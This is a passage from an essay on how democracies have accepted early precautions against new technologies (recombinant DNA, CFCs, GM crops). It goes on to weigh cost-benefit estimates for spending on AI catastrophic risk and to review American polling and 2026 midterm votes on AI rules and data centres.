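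The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the scale into guidelines in June 1976. At first they bound only research it funded (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies complied voluntarily. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued them, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he hurried partly because scientists were starting to drift away from the Asilomar agreement and critics in several communities were threatening to seek local rules or bans. He believed federal guidelines would protect scientists' freedom to continue their experiments.

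Members of Congress wanted something stronger and introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978. Some would have licensed researchers and laboratories, and others would have stopped all the work pending a risk assessment. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Fredrickson recalls that legislators lost their enthusiasm after strong appeals from scientists and their organisations. His account contains no sign that voters objected to the cost, so organised interests seem to have stopped the bills.

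Within six months Fredrickson could see that the guidelines were too strict. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. But the guidelines had no procedure for revision, and new ones did not take effect until January 1979. NIH then relaxed them quickly. In 1981 it exempted research with the standard strain, which about 80% of studies used.

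In 1982 the advisory committee considered making the guidelines voluntary, but voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. A revised edition was still in force in 2002, when NIH updated it (NIH 2002).

This case is encouraging because it suggests that precautions need not be permanent. It is a much weaker test of what the public will tolerate, because the delays fell on a few thousand researchers. Those researchers also strongly influenced when the rules were relaxed. That may have led to good decisions, since they understood the experiments, but it would also have made it easier to dismiss a real danger. In late 1978 the government added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

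### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so losing it would let more of that light reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

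Many shoppers had already switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. Manufacturers could use other propellants, which were usually cheaper than CFCs but more flammable. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foam, where substitutes would have been expensive. The European Community only partly cut its use of CFCs in spray cans, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production was rising back towards its old peak.

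In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established what was causing the ozone hole, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the talks had set the hole aside for that reason. The hole probably still made the public and politicians more receptive to limits on CFCs. Within months of the agreement, scientists had strong evidence that CFCs were responsible, and in 1990 governments strengthened the treaty to end CFC production. Every country in the United Nations has since joined it.

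The treaty was also a bargain. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the country about $21 billion up to 2075 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures it would have passed the simple test for a precaution even if there had been only a 1% chance that the theory was right:

1% × $3.6 trillion = $36 billion > $21 billion

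DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits on them in 1986. It could expect to sell substitutes, and a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors. Some consumers noticed the cost in the 1990s, when coolant for older car air conditioners became so expensive that smugglers brought it in through Miami. But few voters had to give up anything they valued, so the ozone case is a poor guide to how they would react to a large sacrifice.

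### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Community decided in 1990 to require official permission for any release of a genetically modified (GM) organism. The first GM food to reach shops, an American tomato, did not go on sale until 1994. From 1998 to 2004, European governments blocked all approvals of new GM crops. Since 2015 the European Union has let member states ban the growing of GM crops it has approved, and more than half of the states have done so in all or part of their territory.

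These restrictions have lasted without any evidence that GM crops make people ill. The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2016 and found no greater risk to health from the GM foods on sale than from conventional ones. But when the first large shipments of GM soya arrived in autumn 1996, many Europeans had good reason to distrust anyone who told them a new food was safe. That March, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people.

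Europe's restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops have cost shoppers little, partly because they still allow imports of GM animal feed. Europe imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year to feed its animals, most of it genetically modified. European farmers and plant scientists have given up more. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim's 2014 review of 147 studies found that, on average, GM crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%. But the gains were larger in poor countries, so European farmers would probably have gained less.

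Swiss voters have decided on such restrictions directly. In 1998, two-thirds of them rejected a proposal to ban genetically modified animals and many patents, after drug companies and scientists had warned that it would damage medical research. In 2005, nearly 56% approved a five-year ban on growing GM crops, which parliament has extended several times. Voters could easily imagine needing a new medicine, but few had any use for GM maize. The two proposals differed in other ways, but the results fit the idea that people will support a precaution when they don't expect to miss what it takes away.

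Even these rules may loosen. In December 2025 European negotiators agreed to relax the requirements for many gene-edited plants.

### What the rules had in common

| Rule | Harm visible at the time | Who paid first | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing of reactors, 1954 | None from civil reactors, but two bombed cities | Utilities and their customers | Yes, and stricter after 1979 |
| US safety clearance for drugs, 1938 | 105 deaths | Drug companies | Yes, and stricter after 1962 |
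| US proof that drugs work, 1962 | About 10,000 children with birth defects, nearly all abroad | Drug companies and waiting patients | Yes, with faster routes since AIDS |
| US recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | None | Researchers | Yes, but much relaxed by 1982 |
| US ban on CFC spray cans, 1978 | None | Makers of CFCs and spray cans | Yes, and a wider phase-out followed |
| Austrian ban on nuclear power, 1978 | No major civil accident | Owners of the finished plant | Yes |
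| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone loss, but no known victims | Makers and users of CFCs | Yes, and governments tightened it |
| European GM rules, from 1990 | None from GM crops, but mad cow disease from 1996 | Seed companies and farmers | Yes, with some easing agreed in 2025 |

Democracies can restrict a technology before it hurts anyone. Only the two drug laws followed deaths or injuries from the kind of product they regulated. But most of the other dangers were partly familiar. People knew what an atomic bomb, an epidemic or cancer could do, so they only had to imagine a new way for a known harm to reach them.

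Respected scientists also gave the early warnings about DNA and ozone, and could explain step by step how the harm would happen. That probably made up for some of the missing evidence, but it did not guarantee that they were right. Fears about ordinary DNA experiments were greatly exaggerated, while warnings about CFCs, if anything, understated how fast ozone would disappear over Antarctica.

In most cases the burden fell first on companies or professionals, and ordinary people had a substitute or did not know what they were missing. The main exception is expensive electricity from American reactors, though safety rules were only one reason for the expense. These rules are therefore good evidence that governments can impose precautions early, but weak evidence of how much the public would have given up for them. Industry opposition did not prevent most of the rules, but it narrowed several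 of them. The spray-can ban, for example, did not cover refrigerators.

### A fairer sample of risks

Like the famous cases of rearmament, these famous rules are a biased sample. People forget minor restrictions that worked without attracting attention, and they may never hear of a technology that a regulator discouraged before anyone invested in it. They are even less likely to remember bills that failed in committee.

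Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid this problem. They gathered nearly 12,000 entries from 403 published lists of risks, merged duplicates to get 2,878 separate risks, and drew 100 of these at random. Two of the researchers independently judged, for each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004, whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rule. A risk scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell.

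The average over the whole period was very close to zero. Europe became slightly stricter after about 1990, but between the first five years and the last five the average rose by only 0.06, after the researchers gave more weight to the judgements they were surest of. Three risks out of 100 moving from −1 to +1 would have been enough to produce that change:

3 × 2 ÷ 100 = 0.06

The most common pattern was no difference in any year, which was true of 33 of the 100 risks. For 12 of these, the researchers found no regulation on either side, so some of the apparent agreement may reflect missing information.

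These results contradict a popular account, described in The Regulatory Review, that the United States was usually stricter than Europe until about 1990 and that Europe has usually been stricter since. The political scientist David Vogel argued this in a 2012 book and attributed the change partly to shifts in public opinion. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues reply that only 5% of the risks in their sample showed the switch he describes. They think Vogel was misled by choosing prominent cases.

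Random selection is the better method for comparing the two sides overall. But Hammitt and colleagues counted every risk equally, so a major difference over GM food mattered no more than a difference over a minor hazard. They also compared laws as written, not as enforced. Most importantly for the claim about disasters, they could not record whether a rule came before or after the harm. A study that recorded this might start with a list of dangers that worried people in 1970, then follow each one to see whether harm or regulation came first. It would still miss dangers nobody had thought of by then.

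Wiener and colleagues also report case studies in which Europe and the United States took precautions against different things. Europe became stricter about GM food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became stricter about tobacco, fine particles in the air and mad cow disease. The United States had hardly any cases of mad cow disease, which killed far more people in Europe, but it still turned away blood donors who had spent long periods in Britain. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, summarise the overall pattern as "occasional and selective".

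Wiener and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to particular crises and to the people and institutions that dealt with each risk, not to a general national attitude. If they are right, a country that is cautious about food may be much less cautious about air pollution, and its record on older technologies is a poor guide to what its voters would accept for a new one.

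## How much AI precaution would voters' own interests justify?

Shulman and Thornley argue that protection against AI is worth the money to voters themselves. They think Americans alive today would gain from much more spending to prevent AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, even if those Americans cared nothing about future generations. If Shulman and Thornley are wrong, voters might refuse to pay simply because the protection isn't worth the money to them.

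Many longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, base the case for precaution on future generations rather than on voters' own interests. If humanity survives, enormous numbers of people may live good lives, so they regard extinction as an overwhelming loss. Shulman and Thornley reply that on this view almost any sacrifice now would be worth a tiny cut in the risk. A government that acted on it might build underground colonies whose residents never leave and pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security and medical care. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable because most citizens would reject it.

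They also think the extra sacrifice would achieve little, because each precaution reduces risk by less when others are already in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak destroys civilisation, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak cuts the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, but by only 0.25 points if a monitoring system has already halved the chance that an outbreak destroys civilisation.

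### The sum for people alive now

Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates for the next 100 years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war.

chance of avoiding all three = 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 83%

That leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of fewer than 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one within ten years is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or about 1%, which is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

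They put a price on reducing that risk by using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from willingness to pay. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average, and that total is the value of a statistical life. American agencies mostly infer it from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

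Shulman and Thornley assume that a package of precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. They use the lowest value of a life, discount at a high rate of 7% a year, and assume the benefit arrives only after ten years.

American lives saved on average = 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000

value = 180,000 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

value today = $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

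The United States could spend up to $646 billion on the package, or nearly $2,000 per American, before it cost more than it was worth. It is expected to cost less than $400 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and those years alone are worth $517 billion.

The 0.1-point reduction is their judgement, and is about a twentieth of the estimated risk. If the risk were ten times smaller and the package removed the same share of it, the ceiling would also be ten times lower.

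| Assumptions | Most worth spending | If the risk is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point cut, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | $65 billion |
| 0.5-point cut, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $3.2 trillion | $323 billion |
| 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | $805 billion |

With the smaller risk, the $400 billion package passes a cost-benefit test only on the most favourable assumptions, though Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions more realistic than the cautious ones.

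But very little of the package is for AI. Of about $320 billion in itemised costs, AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion and pandemics for nearly all the rest. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it reduces the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the risk from AI is only a tenth of Ord's estimate, the money would have to remove about 1.5% of that risk. Modest spending on AI safety could therefore be justified even if the danger is much lower than Ord estimates, provided that the spending achieves this reduction.

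### Much larger sums

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only AI and begins with Covid-19 as a comparison. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when the disease threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

Jones then models a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model gives no weight to future generations. Jones calculates that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. When Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations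 and zero in 33%. If the initial risk is 0.1%, the best level is zero.

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. Jones values eliminating the entire half percentage point of removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet ten years of spending at 15.8% would cost more than 150% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one. If it included the cost of all ten years, even the first dollar would cost more than it was worth under the baseline assumptions.

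The disagreement is then mainly about how much spending can reduce the risk. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would cut it by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume for their whole package. Neither figure comes from data. The best argument for spending is that some cheap measures work well, but that does not justify spending a large share of GDP on whatever measures are available.

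Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach the highest figures. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They imagine a benevolent planner who can pay to make a risky AI future safe. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up about 70% or more of consumption every year, for ever. Even for a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10%.

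Most of this sacrifice would come from wealth that does not exist yet. In one of the main examples, AI makes consumption grow by 30% a year and the planner gives up 87.5% of consumption. Even so, people would be consuming more than they do today within eight years. This is weak evidence of how much voters would give up from their present incomes.

The results also depend on how much people gain from getting richer. The 70% figure assumes that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. On that assumption, the planner in the same example would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction if the only alternative were doing without transformative AI. Growiec and Prettner think it more realistic that the gains level off, in which case the planner would accept a chance of at most 0.28%.

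Another important assumption is the value of being alive at all. The results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the bare minimum, the level at which the model treats life as no better than death. A multiple of about 100 would fit the official value of a statistical life better, and would reduce the lowest figure for removing a 10% risk from 69% of consumption to about 43%, which is still very large.

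### Are the probabilities just guesses?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using numbers like Ord's at all. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction by AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. Participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

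A good forecasting record does not settle who is right, because it is almost no evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who never gives a probability below 1%.

Shulman and Thornley's reply that rough estimates are often good enough is convincing for the $10 billion. Even if the superforecasters are right, the spending would need to remove only a few per cent of the risk to be worthwhile, and a government that spends nothing is also relying on a guess. But the same reasoning would justify spending on almost any imagined disaster if someone gave it a small probability, so there must also be good reasons to think that the danger is real and the precaution would help.

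Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about restrictions. They argue that a government must be able to justify a policy, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, to the people who bear its costs. A company that loses its business under such a rule deserves a better reason than a risk estimate that other experts put a hundred times lower. Taxpayers who each contribute a few dollars to research have a much weaker objection.

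### Do small risks scale up?

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, so applying it directly to large ones would be a mistake. At $10 million per life, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million per person, about twelve times annual GDP per head, which few people could pay. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, allows for this with a model in which each further dollar given up hurts more as people become poorer.

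Shulman and Thornley largely avoid the problem because their cautious package reduces each American's risk of death by about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is close to the risks that economists study. It is less clear whether people value protection from a shared catastrophe as much as protection from an accident at work. Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity may be more averse to extinction than individuals are to their own deaths, since other people survive an individual's death and can have children. If so, the usual figures are too low.

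### The cost of waiting

None of these sums includes the cost of delaying AI, which is the main thing people would give up under strict licensing or compute controls. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the case against long delays from the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and would have 1,400 if it succeeded in keeping their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if:

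(1 − risk that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

In Bostrom's models, when safety research lowers the risk over time, it is often best for developers to delay launch, usually by months or a few years. The best delay is longer if people dislike gambling with the years they already expect to have. Bostrom warns that the models alone do not support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could make AI more dangerous.

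The timing models overstate the harm of a short delay. They assume that one person in 40 dies each year, or about 200 million people worldwide, but actual deaths are 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. They also leave out that many living people want humanity to continue after them.

The objection is still serious, because if AI ended nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, each month of delay would mean about 5 million more deaths. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points would also save 5 million lives on average. A rule that delayed AI by a year would then have to reduce the risk by more than a percentage point to be worthwhile. If new treatments still took decades to develop and reach patients, a much smaller reduction would be enough. Self-interest therefore supports safety research much more clearly than it supports a long pause.

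### Good value, few votes

Shulman and Thornley call their approach democratically acceptable because citizens would rarely have to pay much more than a precaution is worth to them. But people can reject a policy that would benefit them. Most French people would have gained money from the carbon tax that Douenne and Fabre described, yet few believed they would. American voters gave presidents no credit for disaster prevention that saved about $15 for every dollar spent.

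Shulman and Thornley admit that the public knows little about these risks and that calls for action are "unlikely to win much public favor", but they hope that committed campaigners can change this. They also point out that American agencies must already weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, but that requirement does not oblige Congress to fund anything. More than half of the costs they itemise are for ten years of the pandemic preparations that President Biden requested in 2022, and Congress did not provide the money.

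They put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, citing an estimate for 2020. Spending has surely risen since then, but their package would allow up to $1 billion a year, or about $3 per American. If their risk estimates are even roughly right, self-interest cannot explain why governments spent so little. The public would probably tolerate paying $3 a year. Voters may not have heard of the danger or may not believe in it, and politicians may see no reward for acting before voters are convinced. However, a voter who expects AI to bring cures soon could have a selfish reason to oppose strict controls on it.

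## What costs do people say they would accept for AI safety?

Pollsters could find out whether Americans would pay $3 a year each for AI safety. They have often asked whether people fear AI and want rules for it, but people can say yes to both without deciding what they would give up for it. The more useful surveys make people choose between safety and something else they want.

Concern about AI is widespread in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys that November,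 and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

Most Americans wanted AI to be carefully managed well before it became part of their daily lives, and it did not take a disaster to persuade them. Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018, and 82% agreed that AI or robots needed careful management. But respondents could agree without accepting any cost, and more of them supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%).

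AP-NORC also asked what the government's priorities should be. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. People could call every goal important, so the answers show which goals they prioritize but not what they would give up for them.

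### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI: three pairs about the workplace, three about policing and three about war. The proposals varied at random in three features:

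- **Purpose:** protecting people's safety against harm from AI, or strengthening innovation in AI.
- **Who writes the rules:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety, and this effect was similar for work, policing and war. On average, they also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but each of these effects was about a quarter as large.

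The 12 points understate how people divided when they had to choose between safety and innovation, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose. In the other 57%, the gap works out like this:

12 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 21 points, or about 61% for safety and 39% for innovation

That is a clear majority, but well short of the eight in ten Americans who rated human control highly when they did not have to choose. About four in ten participants failed an attention check. The preference for safety was slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably don't explain it.

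The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China it was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth driven by technology. Chinese participants preferred regulation at the national level, while Americans had no clear preference about the level. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the two leading AI powers will limit AI together.

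People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally, preferred safety more strongly. Being on the left or the right made little difference, though this might change if party leaders took opposite sides.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" participants, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 who had none of these. Safety's advantage was 8.5 points smaller among the elite. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and few of the elite participants can have been politicians. But if politicians resemble other well-paid professionals and assume that voters think as they do, they may underestimate how cautious the public is.

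None of the proposals required people to accept a drawback in exchange for safety, such as a higher tax, a lost job or a longer wait for a new medicine. In Bechtel and Scheve's climate experiment, raising the monthly cost to households from the lowest to the highest level reduced support by about 30 points. If a cost reduced support for AI rules by even half as much, the loss would outweigh the 12-point advantage of safety.

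### When the question names a cost

Some American pollsters have mentioned a drawback when asking about AI rules. In March 2025 the polling company Change Research asked voters to choose between strict rules to make AI safe and fair, "even if it slows innovation", and fewer rules, even if that made AI riskier. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% chose strict rules and 20% chose fewer.

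In April 2026, the company asked 2,702 registered voters about a more specific cost, that the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. A majority still preferred stricter rules, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Voters did value that lead. In the 2025 poll, 65% of them, and 80% of Republicans, thought it was worth trying to keep.

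Some Americans support international cooperation on AI only if the United States keeps control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports on an early 2026 survey of 2,036 people by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Support for international cooperation fell by more than a quarter, from 47% to 34%, when it would require the United States to cede control. A treaty to limit computing power would need some shared control, because each country would want to check that the others were complying.

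Fathom also tested whether people would stand by their principles if doing so meant higher costs for taxpayers or legal liability for companies. It concluded that child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards remained top priorities "even when the trade-offs are made explicit". Axios gives no percentages for those tests.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, came closest to asking people to give up a future benefit. In June, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved such systems safe. The institute campaigns for regulation, although it describes its research as independent.

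| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

Most voters preferred going without more powerful AI to leaving it unregulated, but only 21% wanted the ban when they could have new AI with safety standards. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. These answers are compatible if people think standards would provide that control. If they came to believe that standards could not, support for a ban might rise well above 21%.

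None of these results come from asking people about a specific tax, number of lost jobs or length of delay. They are good evidence that many people would accept some loss of speed, and perhaps some loss of advantage over China, but not of how much they would accept. Researchers could find out with an experiment that attaches a monthly household bill to each AI rule, as Bechtel and Scheve did with climate agreements.

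### Would people keep their word?

As in the surveys about paying to fight climate change, respondents didn't have to pay anything, so their answers could easily overstate what people would accept. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support for banning data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, was 57% when the alternative was local data centres with no rules for AI, but 38% when the alternative came with safety requirements and help for workers.

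Voters also care more about other issues than about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey in October 2026, 84% of registered voters said the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*). As with flood defences, people can want AI rules without basing their vote on them.

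Support in a poll may also fall once opponents advertise against a measure. In September 2012, a Los Angeles Times poll found that 61% of Californian voters supported a measure to label genetically modified food, while 25% opposed it. Food and seed companies spent about $45 million against the measure and warned that it would add hundreds of dollars a year to a family's grocery bill. The measure lost in November with just under 49% of the vote. Undecided voters often reject ballot measures, so the campaign may not explain the whole fall. But AI companies could make the same argument about prices against a licensing law.

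Some evidence also suggests that people act as they tell researchers they would. In 2015 Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared survey experiments with real referendums in which Swiss towns had decided immigrants' citizenship applications. Applicants' qualities had very similar effects in the surveys and the referendums. Surveys that asked people to choose between two applicants matched the real votes most closely.

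This is a reason to trust Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people care more about safety than about who writes the rules. It is a weaker reason to trust a figure like 78%, because the Swiss comparison tested how much each quality mattered, not how much support a new policy would have after a campaign.

### Data centres on the ballot

American voters could act on some of these opinions in November 2026, when 47 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in ten states. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) found that the side favouring restrictions won 46 of them and took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

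| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules for approving big projects | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

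These results were close to what people had told pollsters. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57% preferred no local data centres to unregulated ones and 21% disagreed, or 73% to 27% without the undecided. The exact match between poll and vote is partly luck, since the places that held these votes were not typical of the country. But at least on this subject, the opposition persisted when people had to vote.

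The votes are much weaker evidence that people would sacrifice something for safety. A town that turns away a data centre gives up some jobs and tax revenue, but many voters expected to save money. Lundry cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters thought a new local data centre would raise their electricity bills. In a national survey by TrueDot.ai, which OpenAI paid for, 23% of registered voters named higher bills as their main worry about data centres and 15% named harm from AI.

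Voters also gave less support to measures about procedures than to measures about buildings. The five measures on how to approve big projects, which did not mention data centres, averaged only 51% support. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could go ahead. Licensing is also a procedure, so it may do worse in a referendum than in polls, although five local votes are weak evidence.

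### Did AI change how people voted?

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, compared with 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. In the TrueDot.ai survey just before the election, only 3% called data centres the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th out of 15 issues.

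An experiment in the same survey, which Lundry describes, helps to explain the difference. TrueDot.ai asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said they had. Many people apparently say an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes that it did.

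Candidates who opposed data centres did well. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals for new data centres. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

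But Democrats did well generally that year, winning control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to anger over data centres. Voters were also unhappy about prices and the war, so many of these candidates might have won anyway.

Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) suggest that party loyalty usually outweighed opposition to data centres. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but 62% of Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their community, and Republicans still voted mostly for their own party.

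Suppose the 3% of voters who put data centres first would otherwise have split evenly between the parties, but all voted for the candidate who opposed data centres. That candidate's lead would grow by three percentage points. This would decide a close race, but not one as clear as Brown's, unless the issue mattered more in Ohio than nationally or influenced people who ranked something else first.

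Democrats had little advantage on AI as a whole. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. An exit poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in competitive areas (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). The two polls asked about different things, and the Democrats' lead on data centres may have more to do with electricity bills than with AI, though the campaign may also have moved opinion.

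### What the money bought

The AI industry campaigned in 2026 mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by the end of October the industry's groups were changing tactics as they faced opposition from both parties.

Cryptocurrency and AI groups did poorly in the races where their money could have mattered. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. They could still claim many victories, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that these came in races their candidates were always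 going to win.

The AI industry's opponents had money too. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million from AI super PACs that favoured light regulation and $44.4 million from those that wanted more safety rules or opposed the industry on other grounds. Cryptocurrency groups account for much of the difference between these sums and White's. Since both sides were well funded, the midterms did not test what happens when companies far outspend everyone else, as they did over food labels in California.

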